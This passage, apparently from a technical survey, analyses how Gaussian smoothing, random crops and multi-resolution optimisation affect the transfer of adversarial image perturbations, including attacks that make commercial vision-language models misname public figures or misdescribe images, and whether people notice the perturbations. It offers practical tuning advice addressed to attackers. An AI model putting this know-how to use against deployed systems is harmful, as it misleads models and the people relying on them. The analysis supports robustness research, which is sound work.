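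| Kernel width | Sigma set to 0.5 | Sigma set to 1 | Sigma set to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.84 |
| 15 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 2.87 |
| 21 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 2.99 |

Increasing the kernel size therefore stops mattering once the kernel is about six sigma wide. But the weights of a 3-by-3 kernel can never have a standard deviation above 0.82 pixels, however large sigma is. Guesmi and Shafique's strongest setting gives 0.69, so their sweep ended near this limit and could not reach the point at which input blur becomes too strong.

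A test of kernel size also tests sigma if the two increase together, as they did in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*.

### Very smooth perturbations without a sign step

The widest range of strengths appears in work by Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*. Their attack looks for the smallest smooth change that makes the surrogate err. At each step it finds the nearest point $x_p$ on the surrogate's decision boundary and the direction $w$ perpendicular to the boundary there. It blurs that direction with a Gaussian $g$ and moves the image along the result until it should reach the boundary:

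$$r=\frac{w^\top(x_p-x)}{w^\top(g*w)}\,(g*w).$$

This method smooths the gradient but omits the sign function, which restores fine detail in the usual attacks. The finished perturbation is a sum of blurred steps, so it stays smooth. Ordinary clipping to the valid brightness range would reintroduce sharp edges, so Dabouei and colleagues spread each correction over neighbouring pixels with the same kernel.

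The formula also shows that smoothing requires a larger perturbation. If $d$ is the distance to the boundary and $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its blurred version, the step has length $d/\cos\theta$. A stronger blur increases $\theta$ and therefore the length of the step.

That growth complicates Dabouei and colleagues' results on defences. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without using any knowledge of the defences. One defence, MagNet, uses trained networks to move an image closer to typical natural images.

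| Defence | Plain iterative attack | Sigma 1 | Sigma 3 | Sigma 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on iterative attacks | 21.0% | 57.2% | 67.3% | 72.8% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 18.7% | 54.5% | 62.8% | 73.6% |
| Guided denoiser | 9.3% | 43.7% | 57.2% | 66.2% |
| MagNet | 10.7% | 46.4% | 65.5% | 52.6% |
| Training on smooth perturbations with sigma 1 | 22.8% | 11.5% | 42.9% | 53.4% |

Success rises steeply with sigma almost everywhere, but some of the rise must come from the size of the perturbations, which were free to grow as they became smoother. The frequency-mask experiments, in which coarser perturbations transferred worse on CIFAR-10, held the budget at 8 levels, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Size is a less likely explanation for the last row, because the defence stopped most perturbations as smooth as those it was trained on but let through about half of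 the smoothest ones.

On ImageNet, Dabouei and colleagues rescaled every perturbation so that its largest change was 16 levels. The success rate for transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet-101 was 12.6% without smoothing, 15.8% at a sigma of 5 and 20.7% at a sigma of 10. For transfer from ResNet-101 to Inception-v3, the corresponding rates were 15.0%, 18.8% and 22.5%. Linear and uniform kernels gave similar gains. These rates are low for a budget of 16, probably because the attack stops as soon as it fools the surrogate. The rescaling may also favour smoothing, because a rough perturbation with a few tall peaks has to shrink everywhere to fit those peaks within the limit, while a smooth one can stay close to the limit over broad areas.

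In another test they computed universal perturbations, each a single pattern meant to fool a network on most photographs, using VGG-16 as the surrogate. Here transfer passed a peak:

| Sigma | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-161 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.8% | 63.4% | 52.9% | 54.6% |
| 1 | 66.0% | 66.8% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| 5 | 69.9% | 70.3% | 57.6% | 58.6% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 69.1% | 55.9% | 61.6% |

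Dabouei and colleagues explain the decline on three of the networks by saying that smoother perturbations need to be larger. Under a fixed size limit, the perturbation must become too weak beyond some sigma. The declines are under 2 points, so the peak is broad.

### Smoothing the output of a generator

A trained generator perturbs a new photograph in one pass instead of many gradient steps. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained generators against Inception-v3 on different image datasets. The generator can change the image by any amount, and clipping then brings every pixel to within 16 levels of the original. The smoothed version applies a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter with a sigma of 1 to the generator's output before clipping.

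| Training pictures | Three clean networks | With smoothing | Three adversarially trained networks | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 99.5% | 96.6% | 69.6% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet photographs | 98.2% | 92.6% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

Smoothing lowered the errors of clean networks by 3 to 6 points and raised those of adversarially trained networks by 12 to 25. The published results for a third generator, trained on comics, show the same pattern, but its smoothed figures for the defended networks are identical to another attack's and are probably a copying error. In a separate test on 5,000 images, smoothing the output of the ImageNet generator raised the defended networks' errors by about 14 points with a perturbation budget of 16 but by only 6 with a budget of 32, apparently because a larger budget has some of the same effect as smoothing.

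When Naseer and colleagues enlarged the kernel, attack success fell on both the clean and the defended Inception-ResNet-v2, and a 3 by 3 kernel worked best against the defended one. They attribute the fall to filtering the output before clipping it. Suppose that, in a flat part of the photograph, the output differs from the original by 40, −20, 40, −20. Clipping alone turns these differences into 16, −16, 16, −16, which uses the whole budget of 16. Filtering first with the kernel $(1,2,1)/4$ makes every difference 10, so clipping changes nothing, and the perturbation is smoother but uses less than two thirds of the budget.

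Their account explains why a large kernel hurts on every target, but not why a small one helps on defended networks, where the gain from discarding fine detail must outweigh the loss of perturbation size. Gradient smoothing applies the filter before the sign step, so it keeps the full perturbation budget, which may be why it works with a 15-by-15 kernel.

The length of the generator's training had an effect similar to the filter's. Longer training made the perturbations stronger against the clean network and weaker against the defended one, and perturbations from early in training were smoother.

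### Training the generator through the filter

If the filter weakens a perturbation that the generator designed without it, the obvious remedy is to include the filter in the training. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, call this adaptive Gaussian smoothing. Their generator $G$ receives an image and a chosen wrong label $c$, and the perturbation is

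$$\delta = W*\big(\epsilon\tanh G(x,c)\big),$$

where $W$ is the Gaussian kernel. The function tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1, so the perturbation stays within the budget without clipping. The filter is present both in training and in use, so the generator learns patterns that survive it.

They compared their method with targeted generators built with Naseer and colleagues' method, with and without a 3-by-3 filter added after training. The budget was 16, and the results are averages over eight chosen labels.

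| Surrogate | Smoothing | Surrogate itself | Six clean networks | Three adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | None | 94.2% | 45.1% | 1.6% |
| Inception-v3 | After training | 69.7% | 22.6% | 5.1% |
| Inception-v3 | During training | 93.4% | 51.1% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-152 | None | 96.6% | 40.7% | 14.3% |
| ResNet-152 | After training | 53.6% | 11.8% | 5.8% |
| ResNet-152 | During training | 93.2% | 47.0% | 31.2% |

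With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, smoothing after training reduced success even on the defended networks, the only ones where smoothing usually helps. It probably ruined the targeted pattern, since success on the surrogate itself fell from 96.6% to 53.6%. Smoothing during training avoided nearly all of that damage. Yang and colleagues also replaced clipping with tanh and used one generator for all eight labels, so the higher success rates can't be attributed to the filter alone.

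The timing of the smoothing mattered much less for untargeted attacks. On the defended Inception-ResNet-v2, smoothing during training raised the error rate by 37.9 points and smoothing afterwards raised it by 37.4. An untargeted perturbation can lose part of its pattern and still cause some error, whereas a targeted one has to keep the features of a particular class.

In the 2018 contest, gradient smoothing made targeted attacks transfer to NASNet. But in the same experiments, with one surrogate and a budget of 16, the targeted momentum attack with gradient smoothing and a five-pixel kernel succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on every other network. The contest attack used five surrogates and twice the budget, so gradient smoothing evidently needs one or both of these to produce targeted transfer.

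### Smoothing in latent space

*Latent Transfer Attack* applies the filter to the compressed representation that the attack edits, rather than to the image or its gradient. The image generator Stable Diffusion produces this representation by turning a 256-by-256-pixel image into a 32-by-32 grid. The attack runs for 150 steps and, after every ten, blurs the accumulated change to the grid, by default using a 3-by-3 kernel with a sigma of 0.5.

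With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, average success fell from 97.8% at a sigma of 0.3 to 89.9% at 0.5 and 82.3% at 1.2, while the image-quality scores improved. The average covers nine clean networks, including the surrogate. Changing the kernel size hardly affected success, which stayed between 89.7% and 89.9%. At a sigma of 0.5, the weight two positions from the centre is 0.03% of the central weight, so widening the kernel barely changes the filter.

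These sigmas blur more than they appear to, because one grid position corresponds to eight pixels and the filter is applied repeatedly. A change made in the first ten steps goes through the filter 15 times, which at the default setting is equivalent to a single blur of about 1.8 positions, or 14 pixels.

The falling curve also reflects a change in the size of the perturbation. The attack penalises changes above 16 levels but does not clip them. Without smoothing, its images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 19.8 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 26 levels. With the default smoothing, the figures were 22.3 decibels and about 20 levels. If every change had stayed within 16 levels, the ratio would have been at least 24 decibels. Smoothing therefore made the perturbations smaller as well as smoother, and either change could have reduced transfer. The sweep also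 tested only clean targets, leaving out the defended networks, where smoothing has helped most.

### Choosing a strength

The best values of sigma in these studies range from almost 0 to 10 pixels, but much of that spread comes from differences between the methods. Filters applied before a sign step leave the perturbation at full size, while filters applied to a finished perturbation shrink it. Some of the attacks also fix the size of the perturbation, and others let it vary. The images differ in size too, so a sigma of 5 pixels is 16% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but about 2% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph. An attacker therefore can't reuse a sigma from one kind of smoothing in another, and should scale it to the image even within one kind.

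In studies that tested both defended and clean networks under a fixed budget, attacks on the defended networks benefited from stronger smoothing. Guesmi and Shafique's curve for defended networks kept rising after the curve for clean convolutional networks had levelled off, and Naseer and colleagues' small kernel helped against one group and hurt against the other. It is therefore sensible to choose the filter strength on a spare model of the same kind as the expected target. A sharp drop in success on the surrogate, like the one from 96.6% to 53.6%, is a sign that the filter is destroying the attack. An attacker who uses a generator can avoid much of that loss by training it through the filter.

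The best strength for blurring the input itself is still unknown. Finding it would require running a plain momentum attack with a fixed budget while varying sigma from zero to several pixels, using a kernel at least six sigma wide. The targets would need to include clean convolutional networks, transformers, models with input filters, and networks trained on iterative attacks. The pyramid attack's layer test was similar, but it combined blurring with shrinking and used only adversarially trained targets.

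## Transfer to deployed vision-language models and to human observers

In a commercial vision-language model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, an image encoder turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a language model takes the embedding as input. Attackers use public image encoders as surrogates, usually ones from the CLIP family, which were trained to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. The attacker perturbs a photograph until the surrogates give it an embedding close to that of a different picture, then submits it to the commercial model.

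Targeted attacks like these rarely transferred between the classifiers in earlier experiments, but they transfer fairly often between image encoders.

### Naming the wrong person

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, measured how often such an attack changes whom a model recognises. They perturbed photographs of ten public figures, each towards the other nine, with a budget of 8. They then asked four production models to name the person in each of the 90 resulting images.

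| Model | Named the intended wrong person | Failed to name the true person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

The last column counts any answer that does not name the true person, so it probably includes some vague answers. Zhang and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because both declined to identify people.

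The attack in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* transformed the image at each step to improve transfer. Zhang et al. cite Xie et al.'s random resizing for this, but they do not list their transformations or test the attack without them. The appendix varies only the budget and the number of steps. The success rates therefore show that a standard attack works on production models, but not whether blur improves transfer.

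Targeted success was close to zero at a budget of 4 and between 56% and 78% at 16. More steps raised success on three of the models, but success on Gemini peaked at 29% after 10,000 steps and fell to 22% after 15,000. The drop could be due to overfitting to the surrogates, although it amounts to only about six images.

Some of their observations concern the kind of pattern that transfers. When they asked models which of two images had been manipulated, the models chose correctly and pointed to high-frequency noise. Yet a screenshot of a perturbed image still misled reverse image search. When they optimised random pixels towards a written description of a person, a recognisable figure appeared. The perturbations thus seem to combine fine noise with coarse, meaningful shapes. A mild blur in the attack loop would discourage the noise and keep the shapes, but these experiments do not show whether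 that would improve transfer.

### Random crops

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, whose transfer comes mostly from cropping. At each step, the attacker takes a random crop covering between half and all of the image's area, enlarges it to full size and computes the gradient from that view.

In the M-Attack evaluation, each commercial model described both the attacked image and the picture it was supposed to resemble. A language model then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. On 100 images with a perturbation budget of 16, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5.

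That threshold is lenient, since the scoring instructions describe 0.3 to 0.5 as related but not highly similar. In a larger test with 1,000 images, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 87% at a threshold of 0.3 to 40% at 0.7 and 6% at 0.9. The attack usually changes the subject the model reports, but seldom makes the model describe the whole intended scene.

Attacks without cropping reached the highest similarity on the surrogates but transferred worst, and most of them failed. Researchers had seen the same overfitting to surrogates in iterative attacks on classifiers.

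Li and colleagues compared crops with other transformations. Rotating and shifting the image worked fairly well, while changing its colours worked much worse. They suggest that a useful transformation has to give the surrogate different but overlapping parts of the image, which colour changes do not do. Blur does not do this either, but they did not include it in the comparison.

Crops can also be too small. When each crop covered only 10% to 40% of the image, the success rate fell to 57% on GPT-4o and to zero on Claude 3.5. Each crop has to differ from the last one but still contain enough of the scene, much as input blur has to leave the photograph recognisable.

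### Averaging over many crops

The successor to M-Attack addresses a weakness in using one crop per step. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that successive crops gave almost unrelated gradients, even on the pixels they shared. With the target image fixed, the cosine similarity between two crops' gradients fell below 0.1 once their overlap dropped below 80% of their combined area.

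They attribute this to vision transformers' fixed grid of patches, each 14 to 32 pixels wide in the surrogates used here. A small shift puts different pixels into each patch, which changes the gradient everywhere. The gradient of the convolutional ResNet-50 stayed much more consistent when crops overlapped.

The new attack averages the gradients from ten crops at every step. If each gradient is a shared direction $\mu$ plus a part specific to the crop, and $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of the specific part, then averaging $K$ independent crops gives

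$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k-\mu\Big\|^2=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{K}.$$

Ten crops therefore cut the variance to a tenth. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general bound that allows for correlation between crops. Like the smoothness theorem for noise averaging, this bound does not involve the target, so it cannot guarantee transfer.

The table gives success rates for 100 pairs of images at a budget of 16. SSA-CWA is an older attack that combines the spectrum attack's random frequency changes with a search for flat regions of the loss.

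| Target | SSA-CWA | M-Attack | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12% | 40% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13% | 24% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17% | 85% | 97% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | 95% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 88% | 95% |

M-Attack's successor still outperformed it on 1,000 pairs, raising success from 28% to 53% on GPT-6 Astra and from 26% to 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol. Crop averaging accounts for only part of this gain, because the successor also uses different surrogates, adds images similar to the target and changes the momentum step.

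Removing crop averaging lowered success from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 44% on GPT-6 Luna. Both drops are smaller than the difference between two experiments with apparently the same settings, in which the full attack scored 58% and 76% on GPT-6 Luna. A separate test gives further evidence that crop averaging helps, since success on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rose by 8 to 10 points as the number of crops per step went from 5 to 40.

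Some of the benefit comes from extra computation. The successor did better in 100 steps than M-Attack did in 500, but it used ten crops per step, so it computed 1,000 gradients per surrogate to M-Attack's 500.

### How cropping differs from blurring

Blurring, cropping and adding noise all make it harder for a perturbation to depend on one exact view of the image. A blur removes fine detail but leaves every object in place, while a crop moves and resizes objects but keeps most of their detail. Guo and colleagues' pyramid varies the level of detail.

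For transformer surrogates, position may be the more important of these. Blurring does not shift the photograph relative to the patch grid, so the perturbation can still fit that alignment. Filtering the gradient at the usual strengths does not prevent this either. A Gaussian with a sigma of 1 keeps 93% of a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, and halving the pattern takes a sigma of about 3.

Smoothing could help with a smaller part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues found that transformer gradients have narrow spikes, and that two similar gradients can look unrelated because their spikes miss each other by a few pixels. Blurring two spikes that are $d$ pixels apart gives them a cosine similarity of

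$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{4\sigma^2}\right).$$

After smoothing with a sigma of 1, the cosine similarity between two single-pixel spikes is 0.37 if they are two pixels apart but only 0.02 if they are four pixels apart. Smoothing can therefore compensate for small misalignments, but not for shifts that change the whole pattern.

Cropping also blurs the image slightly, because enlarging a crop by linear interpolation adds pixels that are weighted averages of their neighbours. A pattern of one-pixel stripes loses about half its amplitude on average, roughly as much as with the weakest blur that Guesmi and Shafique tested. An attack with crops may therefore already have some of the benefit of a mild blur, but neither M-Attack study separates this effect from the change of view.

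SSA-CWA's low scores suggest that varying the frequencies in the surrogate's input is not enough against these targets, even though the spectrum attack did well on ordinary classifiers. The comparison is confounded, because SSA-CWA also uses different surrogates and a different optimisation method. Perturbation size does not explain the poor results, since SSA-CWA's perturbations were on average about twice as large as M-Attack's within the same budget.

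The case for adding a blur may be strongest when the commercial model receives a filtered image. Zhao and colleagues tested two filters on older models. JPEG compression lowered the successor attack's success rate on GPT-4o only from 99% to 97%, while DiffPure lowered it to 72% at a mild setting and 7% at a strong one. Gradient smoothing helped against DiffPure in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, so it might help here too, but Zhao and colleagues did not test that combination. Yuan and colleagues' frequency filter shows that gradient smoothing can easily be added to attacks on commercial models.

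### Optimising at several resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, brought coarse structure into the attack in another way. Their paper is mainly about a defence in which a classifier receives several noisy, low-resolution versions of an image at once. For the attack, they built the perturbation as a sum of patterns at different resolutions and optimised all of them together. If $p_r$ is the pattern at resolution $r$ and $U_r$ enlarges it to full size, the perturbation and its gradients are

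$$\delta=\sum_r U_rp_r,\qquad \nabla_{p_r}J=U_r^{\top}\nabla_\delta J .$$

With plain gradient steps of equal size, the perturbation then moves in the direction $\sum_r U_rU_r^\top\nabla_\delta J$. For a coarse pattern, $U_r^\top$ sums the gradient over a block of pixels and $U_r$ spreads the total over that block. The attack therefore resembles gradient smoothing at several strengths at once, with the unsmoothed gradient included.

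In the earlier one-dimensional example, the gradient alternated between 1.3 and −0.7. Suppose the perturbation is the sum of a full-resolution pattern and a pattern made of eight-pixel blocks. The gradient over each block adds up to 2.4, so the combined direction alternates between 3.7 and 1.7. Every pixel moves the same way, but the fine pattern remains, whereas an ordinary smoothing kernel would have removed it.

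Fort and Lakshminarayanan showed that some images they had optimised on CLIP also misled GPT-4 and Claude 3. These examples establish that such transfer can happen, but not how often it does, or how much the extra resolutions improve transfer over an attack at full resolution alone.

### A blur defence that leaves the image unchanged

Blur has also been used as a defence. In *Typography Leads Semantic Diversifying*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied attacks that make a model include a chosen word in its description of a photograph. They used two open models as surrogates and thirteen others as targets, and reported that some defences, including a Gaussian blur with a 3-by-3 kernel and a sigma of 0.1, did not weaken their attack.

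A blur with those settings does nothing. Relative to the centre of the kernel, the weight of a neighbouring pixel is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1^2}{2\cdot0.1^2}\right)=\exp(-50)\approx 2\times10^{-22}.$$

Even four white neighbours would raise a black pixel's value by only about $2\times10^{-19}$ of a level. Image files store whole levels, so the filtered image is identical to the original. The attack's success after filtering is therefore not evidence that it resists blurring.

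Sigma has to be several times larger before a blur has much effect. At 0.3, a 3-by-3 kernel would remove only 1.5% of the contrast of one-pixel stripes, compared with 43% at 0.5. A useful test of this defence would start at around 0.5 and increase sigma until the model could no longer describe ordinary photographs accurately.

### Whether people notice the perturbation

An attack on a deployed system often has to get past people as well as the model. Zhao and colleagues showed participants 25 images from their attack and 25 unaltered ones, and asked them to label each as perturbed or clean. At a budget of 16, participants identified 42% of the perturbed images and correctly labeled 98% of the clean ones. At a budget of 8, they identified only 27% of the perturbed images, but the attack's success rate on the three GPT-6 models also fell, to between 44% and 51%.

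In a second study, ten participants each saw ten images from each of four attacks and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, which uses a trained generator, 54% of those from SSA-CWA, 32% of those from the new attack and 30% of those from M-Attack. All 40 images were perturbed, so these figures rank the attacks by how visible their perturbations were but do not measure how often people would notice the perturbations in ordinary use.

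Neither study tested smoothed perturbations. If an attacker had to lower the perturbation budget to hide the coarser patterns that smoothing produces, the resulting steep fall in success on commercial models could cancel the benefit of smoothing.

### Fooling people who see an image briefly

A perturbation can also change what people think they see. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, treated people as the target model. Their surrogates were several convolutional networks, each preceded by a layer that imitated the retina by blurring the image more strongly away from the centre of gaze, where human vision is less sharp.

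The retinal layer blurs the input with a width that varies across the image, so the matrix $K$ is no longer symmetric, and passing the gradient back through $K^\top$ is not quite the same as blurring it again.

The design fits the earlier argument about targets that filter their input, because blurring the surrogate's input much as the eye does steers the attack towards changes that a person can perceive.

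Participants saw each image for about 60 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made more errors on the adversarial images than on the unaltered ones. When the photograph belonged to neither class, the perturbation biased their choice towards the class the attacker intended.

Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same perturbations flipped upside down. The flipped versions caused fewer errors, although flipping changes neither a perturbation's size nor its mix of coarse and fine detail. The extra errors from the upright versions therefore came from how they fitted the image, not from their low-frequency content alone.

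People saw the images too briefly to move their eyes or take a second look, so the experiment does not show that the same images would mislead someone with time to study them, as in everyday viewing.

The experiment also did not isolate the effect of the blur. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that both the retinal layer and the use of several surrogates were important, but they did not test people on perturbations computed without the layer. Isolating the blur's effect would require showing participants two sets of perturbations with the same budget, one computed with the retinal blur and one without it.
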